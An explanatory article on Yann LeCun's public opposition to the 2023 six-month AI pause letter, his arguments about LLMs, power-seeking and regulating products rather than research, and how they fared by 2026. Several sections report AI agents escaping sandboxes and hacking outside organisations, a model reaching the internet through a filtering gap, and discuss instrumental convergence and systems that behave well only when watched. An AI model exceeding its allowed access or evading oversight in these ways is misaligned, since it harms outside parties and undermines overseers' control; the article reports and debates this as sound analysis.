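# Yann LeCun's opposition to the 2023 letter calling for a six-month AI pause

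## What did the pause letter ask for, and how did LeCun come to oppose it in public?

Yann LeCun is a French-American computer scientist who helped develop deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. In March 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which owns Facebook, an American nonprofit called the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. LeCun's name appeared among the signatures, but he had not signed and said so the same evening. Over the following weeks he became one of the best-known opponents of the proposal.

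LeCun joined Meta in 2013 and was the founding director of FAIR, its Fundamental AI Research laboratory, according to the World Economic Forum's *Yann LeCun*. He has since left Meta and now chairs Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, which he founded. He remains a professor at New York University.

### The request

The physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn were among the founders of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff wrote the letter after consulting several AI experts, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Two of those experts were Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, and Yoshua Bengio, the founder of the Mila research institute in Montreal and an old friend of LeCun's.

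The central demand of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was that all AI laboratories immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. GPT-4 was the newest large language model (LLM) from the company OpenAI, released two weeks before the letter. Developers train an LLM on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. GPT-4 and the better-known ChatGPT are autoregressive, which means they produce text one piece at a time and feed each piece back in to help predict the next.

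FLI wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, FLI wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium". The day after the release, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) pointed out that the letter did not define a model's power or the method of verification. FLI partly filled the first gap in its FAQ of 31 March by proposing the total computation used in a training run as a proxy for power. A pause could then cover all runs above some threshold, but FLI gave no figure.

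The letter described laboratories racing to build systems that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control. It asked whether people should automate away all jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, or let machines flood information channels with propaganda. OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and FLI replied that this point had come. Some of these worries concerned products already in use. Others concerned AI that equals people across the domains in which people are intelligent, which is called human-level AI here and artificial general intelligence, or AGI, by many writers. LeCun later divided the signatories in much the same way, between those worried about current products and those worried about human-level AI.

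During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write a shared set of safety protocols for advanced AI, with outside experts auditing compliance. A system that met the protocols should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Researchers were meanwhile to improve existing systems, making them more accurate, interpretable and aligned (an aligned system pursues the goals that its designers and users intend). Developers were also to work with policymakers on a longer programme:

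- new regulatory authorities for AI, and a system of auditing and certification
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarks and other means of telling real material from synthetic
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research, and institutions to handle economic and political disruption

FLI conceded that much of this would take longer than six months. It hoped that a pause would let competing companies coordinate and would build the political will for the rest.

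FLI did not ask for a halt to AI development in general, and companies could go on selling and refining the systems they already had. FLI said the request affected only a very small number of organisations. But the training it wanted to pause happens during development, before a product is released. LeCun objected to this because he accepted rules for products but rejected them for research.

### Three laureates, three responses

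LeCun, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's top prize, for their work on deep learning. By the first week of April, LucianoSphere (2023) had already contrasted their reactions to the letter in *On the Open Letter to Halt New AI Developments*.

Bengio signed the letter on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). At a press conference that day, he said governments and other governance bodies needed the six months to understand, audit and verify AI systems, as Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reported. He also warned of a dangerous concentration of power and of tools that could destabilise democracy.

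Hinton did not sign. According to Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*, he thought a pause made no sense because research would continue in China. FLI's answer to this kind of objection was that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. Hinton still took the danger seriously, and in a widely shared video from the same period he called it "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity.

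LeCun also disputed the diagnosis, and he tended to see Hinton's and Bengio's views as closer to his own than they were. In a Facebook discussion with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, he wrote that neither of them believed AI was at all likely to kill everyone. Aaronson replied with Hinton's remark and with a statement Bengio had published on 5 April, which said that not even the leading experts could be certain that such tools would never be used catastrophically. LeCun may still have been right that both men thought the outcome unlikely, since neither quotation gives a probability, but the quotations show that they took seriously a danger he was dismissing.

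### The false signature

FLI's page is dated 22 March, and Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, counted the first anniversary from that day. Press reports suggest the letter came out later. Vice reported that it was released on a Tuesday, which was 28 March, and Kahn's article appeared at 6:34 the next morning, New York time. Most likely, the text dates from 22 March and was released on 28 March. FLI had given the letter to journalists under embargo, and FLI says someone shared it on social media too early.

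When the letter leaked early, FLI had no working check on who was signing. Before the embargo ended, the names of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Bill Gates were at the top of the list. Anthony Aguirre, an FLI co-founder, told Brandon Gorrell of the media company Pirate Wires that both signatures were fake, and that FLI had removed them and tightened its vetting. Altman's name then reappeared, and the rapper Ja Rule's appeared too. Vice also found that impostors had signed as Xi Jinping and LeCun.

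LeCun replied on Twitter at 10:55 p.m. New York time on 28 March, according to the timestamp encoded in the post's ID, that he had not signed the letter and disagreed with its premise. FLI removed his name. It kept collecting signatures but stopped displaying new ones until its staff could check them, and it posted a notice that it had directly verified the names near the top of the list. In the FAQ, it acknowledged that people had "incorrectly and maliciously" added some names, but nobody has established who added LeCun's.

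LeCun denied having signed the letter and opposed it, but it is not clear that he "refused to sign", as many later accounts say. That wording implies that he was invited to sign, and no source shows that he was. FLI wrote that most signatories first heard of the letter when they were asked to sign it, but it did not list the people it had asked.

The list of signatories had more than 1,100 names on 29 March. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023) reported more than 1,800 by 31 March. FLI claimed over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors in its FAQ of the same date, a larger total that probably includes names it was not yet displaying. The count passed 30,000 within six months but barely grew after that, reaching 31,810 in August 2026.

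No laboratory adopted the pause, and a year after the letter Aguirre wrote that the companies had, if anything, sped up. Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop them, and Elon Musk, who had signed it, told an interviewer much the same that June.

### From the denial to the livestream

LeCun was one of many critics in the first days, and they disagreed with each other. Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) described one camp, including the linguist Emily Bender, which held that FLI was exaggerating the power of LLMs and drawing attention away from harms already occurring. Another camp, closer to industry, feared that a pause would sacrifice benefits and give China an advantage. LeCun partly agreed with both camps, since he thought LLMs were overrated and wanted AI research to go faster.

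Andrew Ng, who later argued against the pause alongside LeCun, called the moratorium "a terrible idea" on Twitter as soon as the letter was out. Ng is a computer scientist who helped launch the Google Brain research team and later founded the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI. He argued that only governments could enforce a moratorium, and that it would be even worse for governments to halt technologies they did not understand. LeCun continued to argue against the pause on Twitter, with further posts on 2 April.

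On Friday 7 April, LeCun and Ng argued against the pause together in a YouTube livestream. Ng's company had advertised it as *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea* (2023), with live questions from the audience. The programme included a discussion of "worthwhile concerns about AI", but the two speakers chose which concerns to discuss, and nobody spoke for the letter. The stream drew thousands of viewers, according to VentureBeat's *Titans of AI industry Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun oppose call*.

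Ng introduced the subject, mentioned that "our friend" Bengio had signed, and asked LeCun to begin. LeCun said that a call to delay research and development struck him as "a new wave of obscurantism". He said some signatories feared that a human-level system would eliminate humanity soon after it was switched on, a scenario he thought few people believed. Others, whom he called much more reasonable, worried about systems that were hard to control, got facts wrong or produced toxic text. He agreed that these problems needed work, but not that a pause would help. He said human-level AI was still far off and debate about how to make it safe was premature.

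Ng spoke more about benefits and practicality. He said that better models would help people in education and health care, and that competing laboratories and countries would not slow down if asked. He also discussed a precedent that FLI had cited, the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on rules for recombinant DNA experiments after a voluntary halt. Ng thought those rules had been right because a new pathogen could escape from a laboratory, but he saw no realistic risk of an AI escaping.

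They took four questions from the audience. The first was what would make a pause a good idea. LeCun answered that if a small trial of a product revealed real harm, its makers should stop deploying it, but that this would be no reason to ban research. The second was how to interpret disagreement between experts such as Bengio and LeCun. LeCun said he had known Bengio since the 1980s, when Bengio was a master's student, and attributed their disagreement to politics. He said Bengio thought it was intrinsically bad for companies to control a technology for profit, and that he did not. This matches part of what Bengio had told the press, but omits the fear of catastrophic misuse in Bengio's statement two days earlier. Someone then asked whether a few companies able to afford the computing power would own all the most advanced models. LeCun said he was not concerned, and Ng said he was a little.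 The last question was how students should prepare for work with AI.

VentureBeat's report of the event probably attributes two of Ng's remarks to LeCun. It quotes LeCun as saying that AI was creating "tremendous value" and that a pause would do a lot of harm, but *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)* attributes both passages to Ng. A user of the forum LessWrong produced the transcript with speech-recognition software and then edited it heavily, and it lacks part of Ng's opening remarks as VentureBeat quotes them. However, Ng (2023) made the same argument about lost innovation a week later in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, which supports the transcript's attribution. ETCentric's *Mixed Reactions to 'Pause' on AI Models Larger than GPT-4* (2023) makes a smaller error. It reports that the speakers thought a pause "premature", a word LeCun had used about the safety debate.

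Later in April LeCun argued on Twitter with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone unless its builders stop. Yudkowsky thought the letter's six-month pause was far too short. LeCun also replied to Tegmark in the same days. *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* (Mowshowitz, 2023) preserves much of this material. Mowshowitz was hostile to LeCun, accusing him of bad faith and taking him to be saying that AI posed no threat at all. When a reader objected that the post Mowshowitz had linked made no such claim, he agreed to change the line. The reader took LeCun to mean that the danger was manageable and that we should press ahead, reconsidering later if things looked bleak.

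## Why did LeCun think the letter's fears were premature, and has that held up?

LeCun thought the letter's larger fears were premature because he expected human-level AI to take decades and to work differently from an LLM, so he believed nobody could yet do useful work on its safety. He also thought that even a very intelligent machine would not want to dominate people unless its designers made it want to. His forecast about LLMs has since failed, which weakens his reassurance because he had conceded that LLMs were not safe.

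### From fluent text to seatbelts

In the livestream, LeCun said that people take fluent language as a sign of intelligence, so ChatGPT and GPT-4 made human-level AI seem closer than it was. He thought these models had a very superficial understanding of reality because they had learned almost entirely from text, and that this was one reason they produced convincing nonsense. In autumn 2023 he added on Twitter that autoregressive LLMs had very limited reasoning and planning abilities, and that larger models and more data would not fix this. These tweets are in a collection on Hugging Face.

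LeCun's favourite evidence was that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, yet nobody had built a car with level 5 autonomy, which could drive anywhere without human help. Nor could any robot clear a dinner table and fill the dishwasher, as a ten-year-old can. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox, meaning that chess or writing is often easier to automate than the physical tasks people do without thinking.

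LeCun said there was "no question" that machines would equal or surpass people in every domain of human intelligence within the next few decades. But he expected this to come from new ideas that would also make the systems easier to control. He considered it premature to discuss how to make such systems safe until somebody had a blueprint with at least a chance of working. He compared it to designing seatbelts before there were cars, or safe jet engines before there were aeroplanes. *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'* (Kahn, 2023) reports that he made a similar comparison in June 2023, likening questions about AI safety at that point to asking people in 1930 about the safety of the turbojet.

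The analogy is partly right, since engineers do need to know how a machine works before they can make it reliable. But early cars had no seatbelts, and society could learn from the deaths because each crash did limited harm. The signatories who feared human-level AI were worried about a failure that nobody could correct afterwards. LeCun was also predicting that machines that did not yet exist would be controllable. It was too early to say that making them safe would be easy if nobody could yet say how to do it.

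### A trillion words

LeCun also compared how much LLMs and people read. He said developers had trained these models on about a trillion words, which would take a person reading eight hours a day around 22,000 years. He did not give a reading speed, but 250 words a minute, a normal pace for an adult, comes close to his figure:

- 250 words × 60 minutes × 8 hours = 120,000 words a day
- 120,000 words × 365 days = 43.8 million words a year
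- 1 trillion words ÷ 43.8 million = about 22,800 years

He later updated the comparison in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* gives the new figures as 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, and 170,000 years. These are consistent with the same reading speed if a token averages three quarters of a word. He added that a four-year-old has taken in more data through the eyes than an LLM gets from text. This shifts the argument somewhat, from suggesting that children need far less data than machines to suggesting that they need data of a different kind.

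Either way, the comparison shows that LLMs do not learn as people do. In the livestream, LeCun concluded from it only that their intelligence was not like human intelligence, which is reasonable. But the comparison is weak evidence about how dangerous they are, because the amount of reading a system needed does not limit what it can do afterwards. A system that cannot load a dishwasher may still be able to break into a computer network, and once developers have trained it, they can run many copies.

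### Would an intelligent machine want power?

LeCun had made his second argument in 2019, in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a Scientific American article he wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They wrote that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in the evolution of primates. In their view, intelligence is a means of reaching goals but does not supply them, and animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured it, a process AI never went through. They pointed out that orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, yet live largely alone, and that the females do not seek dominance. They did expect AI to cause other harm, including new kinds of warfare and lost jobs.

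In the livestream, LeCun put more weight on social life as an explanation for the motive to dominate. He said that humans and some other social species have this motive, and that non-social species lack it because they don't need it. He also said designers could give AI objectives that would make it submissive.

The main reply is that a machine could seek power without any such motive. Staying switched on and gaining resources are useful for almost any goal, so very different goals could lead to the same dangerous behaviour. Writers on AI risk call this instrumental convergence. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a 2019 Facebook discussion of the essay in which Stuart Russell, one of the experts FLI later consulted on the letter, defended the idea. He described a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human may switch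 it off, and the robot has a button that disables the human.

Simple arithmetic shows why Russell thought the point undeniable. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the human will switch the robot off first with probability *p*. The robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button. Pressing the button is therefore better whenever *p* is above zero, even if the robot has no hatred or survival instinct.

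LeCun replied that nobody would build such a robot without safeguards. In the example, designers could subtract a penalty *c* for disabling a human. Pressing the button would then earn only 1 − *c*, so the robot would leave the human alone whenever *c* was larger than *p*. LeCun thought designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave such terms out, and rather incompetent not to allow for adding more as problems appeared. He also argued that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee, that it would be vulnerable to physical attack, and that people could build a second machine solely to neutralise it. He thought the second machine would win if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

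Russell and LeCun were each right about their own version of the robot, but they disagreed about whether designers would know which penalties to include. Richard Mallah, another participant, thought there were too many penalties to write down, and that people would have strong incentives to sell AI before it was safe enough.

LeCun said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and gave this as an example of how people can correct a bad objective. Russell answered that Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people, which was what LeCun had said only a stupid designer would do. The example supports both men, since the company made the mistake and later corrected it. It also suggests that LeCun relied too much on designers' good sense, because he gave no reason to think the next bad objective would do as little damage before somebody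 noticed.

Bengio, who was moderating, thought it reasonable to hope that people would solve the problem, though he was not sure they could. He suggested that a 99.9% chance of success might satisfy LeCun and Zador but not Russell, given what was at stake.

A separate objection to the claim about evolution is that selection could still shape AI. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on natural selection and advanced AI, cites Zador and LeCun for the optimists' view that machines will lack a hunger for power because they did not evolve. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) found it strange that people who worry about AI catastrophe pay so little attention to evolution. LeCun himself expected a kind of selection to help. In autumn 2023 he endorsed a comparison with dog breeding and wrote that customers and regulators would press companies to get rid of unaligned systems. But people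 can act only on the behaviour they see, so a system that behaved well only when watched could survive.

### The replies of spring 2023

On 5 April, two days before the livestream, Bengio explained in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* why he had signed the letter. He agreed with LeCun that GPT-4 would not become autonomous, and said it would be "technically wrong" to claim otherwise. He was more worried about what people might do with such tools in the coming years, but he also saw no guarantee against someone building dangerous autonomous systems in the foreseeable future. He said he probably would not have signed a year earlier, and that AI's unexpected acceleration had changed his mind.

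In his post, Bengio gives a good answer to the seatbelt analogy, arguing that societies take time to adapt and pass laws, so waiting for a finished design could mean starting too late. He also thought competition after ChatGPT was rewarding the less cautious companies.

LeCun and Bengio may not have been far apart on when human-level AI would arrive. In July 2023, Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that he, Hinton and LeCun had all revised their estimates (Bengio, 2023, *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*). LeCun's own estimate of the "next few decades" is soon enough that one might want to prepare.

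In his Twitter argument with Yudkowsky later in April, LeCun offered corporate law as a model for controlling superhuman AI. He had explained the idea in the 2019 debate, arguing that corporations and governments can already do more than any individual, and that people use laws to align them with the common good. He admitted that this sometimes fails, and called such failures "a considerably more immediate existential threat than AI".

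Yudkowsky answered that people do not become much more brilliant by working in large groups. He doubted that all of Meta's employees together exceeded the mathematician John von Neumann in every respect. If he was right, we can learn little from corporations about controlling something more intelligent than any person. The history of corporations is also less reassuring than LeCun implied. Critics of his argument pointed out that the East India Company raised armies and took over large territories.

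LeCun wrote, apparently in a reply to Tegmark during the same days, that without a semi-credible design they were "discussing the sex of angels", a proverbially pointless debate. He added that, at worst, people would fail to find a way to make such systems safe and would then not deploy them. Taken literally, this rules out anyone deploying an unsafe system by mistake or under commercial pressure, both of which Bengio had raised as possibilities.

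One reader of these exchanges on LessWrong thought that corporate law was a side issue, and that the real disagreement was over how much warning people would get and how reliably companies such as Meta would stop if they could not make their systems safe. This seems right. LeCun called a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from ordinary to overwhelming abilities very quickly, "utterly impossible". The reader agreed that the most extreme version was very unlikely, but gave a takeoff lasting some months a probability of more than 10%. People could safely wait for a blueprint only if LeCun was right about both warning and restraint, in which case there was little need for a pause in 2023.

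### LLMs since 2023

At a Meta event in Paris in June 2023, LeCun predicted that within a few years developers would almost completely abandon LLMs for better and more robust algorithms. That has not happened. In January, Fortune (2026) described LLMs as the basis of all the leading AI models, and this was still true in December.

LLMs have also become much better at the reasoning and planning that LeCun thought they lacked. They now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that he had found it with Claude, the company's LLM. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer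 checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

LeCun could fairly say that developers achieved this partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers and finished tasks, and not just by making models bigger and feeding them more text. That makes it harder to judge his narrower claim that more size and data would not be enough. But he had expected the field to move to a different design, and it has gone much further with LLMs than he thought it could.

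LeCun has adjusted his position somewhat. In a 2026 interview with Axios, reported in Capacity's *Don't listen to CEOs*, he still said that AI was "not very good at reasoning". But in Seoul on 12 October, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he said that AI merely replays knowledge that people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. According to IT之家's *"AI教父"杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he explained that predicting the next word works well where sequences are predictable, as in mathematics and code, but that most information about the real world is much harder to predict. These are large exceptions, since AI companies use software to build better AI.

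His other examples have held up better. In Seoul he again pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice while level 5 cars do not exist, and that no robot can do a new task without training. Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, reported that he also said at the event that LLMs do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions. His company is working on "world models", which are meant to predict how the physical world will respond to an action. Jo (2026), in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world*, reported that he expects the next breakthrough to come from such systems.

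An AI system can be dangerous without matching people in every domain, so the absence of fully self-driving (level 5) cars is weak evidence of safety. LeCun may still be right that LLMs will never reach human-level intelligence, as he said at Davos in January. Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, agreed there that current systems were "nowhere near" it, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought AI would soon replace the work of all software developers.

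The failed forecast matters most for LeCun's argument about safety. In Paris he agreed with people who thought autoregressive LLMs were unsafe, but offered the reassurance that these models were "not the future". He thought they were not controllable, and saw growing evidence that users could always get around their guardrails. But in Seoul he said developers could fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers. He may have changed his mind for good reasons, since developers have learned a lot about training these models. But he can no longer rely on his original argument that a safer design would replace them.

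### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face on their own initiative, one of several incidents that year in which agents escaped their intended limits. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed poor oversight and design. He said the agents were doing exactly what people had asked, but their sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He thought many AI laboratories lacked a basic understanding of cybersecurity. An OpenAI safety researcher had made a similar criticism that week.

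If LeCun is right, the incidents support his claim that AI has no innate drive to dominate. They support Russell's reply too, because the coffee robot also does what its designers asked, and neither the robot nor the agents would need to want power to cause harm.

LeCun's account fits badly with what he said in 2023. He told the journalists in Paris that people were "not stupid enough" to give unlimited power to systems they had not thoroughly tested in sandboxes. Nobody gave these agents unlimited power, so the incidents do not refute him outright. But he had relied on developers being competent, and he now says that leading developers built bad sandboxes, so it is little comfort that the failures were preventable.

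The year also provided some evidence for LeCun's view. The incidents were limited enough for people to study and respond to them, and OpenAI temporarily paused some of its training. This is closer to the gradual failure and repair that LeCun expected than to the sudden catastrophe that Yudkowsky feared. In Seoul, LeCun said that AI develops gradually across many fields, so an AI with superhuman powers could not suddenly appear and rule humanity. He called an AI takeover "science fiction" and said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI was safer than building jets.

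LeCun told Forlini that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He called it "incredibly destructive" for Amodei and Sam Altman to tell the public that AI could kill everyone. Forlini noted that LeCun was the only one of the three Turing laureates who was not deeply concerned about AI.

Hinton sees the same kind of incident as a warning of something worse. In November 2026 he predicted an "AI Chernobyl" that year or the next, in which runaway agents and hacking would paralyse the financial system and cause large power cuts, according to 진 (2026), in *'AI 대부' 제프리 힌턴 "AI, 개발하지 않았더라면 인류에게 더 나았을지도"*. He called for independent licensing of AI, similar to how the US Food and Drug Administration must approve new drugs before companies can sell them.

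## Is it right to regulate products and leave research alone?

LeCun argued that governments should regulate the AI products that reach the public and leave research and development alone. This rule is sensible for most research but a poor guide to training the most powerful models, which is what FLI wanted to pause. LeCun himself described OpenAI's work on such models as product development. In 2026, several models also hacked outside organisations while their developers were still building or testing them.

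### Drugs, cars and aircraft

In the livestream, LeCun said governments should step in when a product endangers public safety, as they do with drugs, cars and aeroplanes. He thought regulating research would only reduce the knowledge people could use to make technology better and safer. This is why he called the pause "obscurantism", which means deliberately keeping people from knowledge.

LeCun said he would stop a product only if it had done real harm in a trial, not because of "imagined harm". He expected AI to become safer as cars had, with better brakes, seatbelts and traffic signals introduced one by one and a regulatory agency eventually checking the results. He saw "no intrinsic qualitative difference" between AI and earlier technologies.

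LeCun's examples of drugs and aircraft only partly support the rule of regulating products and not research. In the United States, regulators leave most laboratory work alone, as he would want, but a company needs their permission to test a new drug on people or fly a prototype aircraft. Regulators act at that stage, long before anything is on sale, because a test can hurt people.

LeCun himself also blurred the line between research and products. He said that with GPT-4 "we're not talking about research and development" but about product development. In his view, OpenAI had turned from a fairly open research laboratory into a company that worked mostly for Microsoft and no longer revealed how its products worked. He called stopping product development "a question", and said some regulation might be acceptable if governments did it well. FLI wanted to pause the training of GPT-4's successors.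 By LeCun's own description, much of that work was product development, so his rule did not clearly exclude the pause, although he spoke as if it did.

LeCun could reply that a product needs regulation only once it reaches the public. The dispute would then be about whether training a model can hurt anyone before its release.

### Harm before release

Ng told LeCun that he agreed with him "almost entirely", but thought some research was dangerous enough to regulate. He gave the example of the DNA research behind the Asilomar rules, because even the most powerful governments could not shut off a pathogen once it escaped. He thought an AI escape was implausible for decades, or maybe centuries.

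In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) cited the Asilomar conference as evidence that scientists had halted risky work before, and argued that the resulting rules had led to huge progress in biotechnology. Ng's objection does not affect this argument, since a halt can be workable whether or not the danger is serious. But FLI also needed to show that AI was dangerous enough to justify a halt, and Asilomar was not evidence of that.

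There was little direct evidence in 2023. Developers had trained GPT-4 largely to predict text, and a model can do little to outsiders while it is only predicting text. Models now also learn by attempting tasks in which they run code and use other tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) counts such training among the company's highest-risk work because it can combine advanced abilities with access to sensitive systems and networks.

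OpenAI tightened its controls that August after an unreleased model had reached external systems during internal testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). The same month, Meta disclosed that a model it was still developing had hacked another organisation's system. An outside testing company had set up the test wrongly, which let the model reach the internet, according to Rep. Lieu's office's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Anthropic admitted that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). These incidents show that a model can harm outsiders before anyone sells it, though none of them is the escape Ng had in mind, in which an AI outsmarts billions of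 people.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development for any model that reached a "Critical" level of capability, whether or not the company planned to release it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, stating that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI's long-term aim is a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those that other safety-critical industries use.

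LeCun's best answer is his explanation of the 2026 incidents, that the sandboxes were badly built. Governments could then require better containment without restricting what researchers study, but they would still be regulating research and development. OpenAI also concluded that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

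Another incident shows why it may not be enough to stop only the product that did harm. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training was supposed to search an offline copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filtering and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, which alone would have left the gap open to its other models. It later paused all other training of its most capable models, as well as their evaluation and use with tools, until it had checked the repair. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as explaining that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet.

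### Critics who wanted more regulation

Several researchers rejected the letter for reasons that give LeCun little support. Emily Bender, a co-author of the first paper the letter cited, accused FLI of misusing it. She and her colleagues had warned against a rush to ever larger language models, but she wrote on Twitter that the risks had never been about "too powerful AI". She was worried about concentrated power, the reproduction of oppression, and damage to the information ecosystem and the environment.

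Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, called the long-term concerns valid but said people had repeatedly used them to divert attention from present harms. He expected the letter's hype to make companies lock down their models even more, which would make security risks harder to address. Timnit Gebru, the founder of the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, found it ironic that FLI wanted to pause models more powerful than GPT-4 while failing to address many concerns about GPT-4.

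In *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, Ng thanked Bender and Narayanan for their criticism. They agreed with him that FLI was exaggerating what AI could do, but that doesn't mean they wanted to leave development alone. Vice quoted Gebru's examples of current harm: "massive data theft" and badly paid African workers traumatised by the work. Both harms happen while companies are building a model, so her complaint is another reason to regulate development. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, wanted more transparency about training data and laws on where and when people can use LLMs.

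FLI replied that it also cared about discrimination, misinformation and the effects on workers, and that it had supported the EU's AI Act. That reply is fair, and some of the letter's longer-term proposals, such as liability for harm, would have applied to existing systems. But the pause would not have applied to them, so Gebru was right about the letter's main demand.

### Power in the hands of a few companies

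Bengio and Tegmark shared Bender's concern about concentrated power. Bengio told reporters that the current concentration was bad for capitalism and that the way companies were developing these tools conflicted with democratic values. Tegmark warned of losing control to "a bunch of unelected people in tech companies".

LeCun agreed that a very small number of companies would gain power and influence, and that profit would motivate them. He thought the answer was to regulate their products. Like Bengio, he opposed secret research, but he disagreed with what he described as Bengio's belief that private control was dangerous in itself.

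LeCun was relying on competition. He said OpenAI had a temporary advantage because its many users gave it data for improving its models, but that most of the underlying ideas had come from Google, FAIR and universities, so others would match or beat its products "within relatively short order". He was right, and by 2026 OpenAI was one of several leaders. That year US officials restricted two Anthropic models, then made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 because its capabilities were similar, as Fortune (2026) reported. For a time, the authorities were more concerned about a rival's models than about OpenAI's.

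OpenAI lost its lead, but power did not spread very widely, because a handful of companies still train the most advanced models. LeCun now sounds more worried about this concentration of power. He had told the livestream audience that it did not concern him, but in June 2026, at the VivaTech trade fair in Paris, he warned that without a variety of AI assistants "democracy is in big trouble", according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. His remedy is open models, whereas Bengio had asked for time so that governments could audit the companies' systems.

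Competition also made a pause harder to arrange, because each company that caught up with OpenAI was another that would have to agree to it.

### The printing press

LeCun compared halting AI to halting the printing press. He said the Catholic Church had resisted the press for fear it would destroy society, and that in a sense it did. People could read the Bible for themselves, which led to Protestantism and a couple of centuries of religious wars, but also to the Enlightenment, science and democracy. The Ottoman Empire, he said, stopped the press to protect religious orthodoxy and political power, and became an "intellectual backwater". He thought stopping AI, which amplifies human intelligence, would be a similar step backwards.

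Historians have good reason to doubt that Ottoman sultans banned printing. In the usual story, Bayezid II banned it in 1485 and his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, on pain of death. *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz, 2017) traced this story to early modern Europe. The Harvard historian Ann Blair summarised the evidence in her *contribution to the MEBB session in tribute to Kathryn Schwartz* (2023). Other writers had mentioned four bans, but Schwartz could find only two decrees about printing, and neither was a ban. One, from 1588, protected European merchants who sold Arabic books. The other, from 1727, allowed Ibrahim Müteferrika to print in Istanbul. The story first appeared in a French book of 1584 by André Thevet, an unreliable traveller who knew no Arabic and gave no evidence.

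Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, also doubt the edict of 1485 but think the sultans placed some severe restriction on printing in Arabic characters. The decree that authorised Müteferrika promised that printing would be "unveiled like a bride" and never hidden again, which suggests that it exempted him from some restriction. Jewish immigrants had been printing in Istanbul since 1493 and Armenians since the 1560s, but in their own alphabets.

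Coşgel and colleagues explain the restriction with a model in which a ruler's revenue is the economy's output multiplied by the share he collects. Printing would have raised output, but it would also have weakened the religious authorities who persuaded people to accept the sultan's rule and pay his taxes. If printing raised output from 100 to 120 but cut the sultan's share from 10% to 8%, his revenue would fall from 10 to 9.6. He would then be better off restricting the press, even though his subjects would be poorer.

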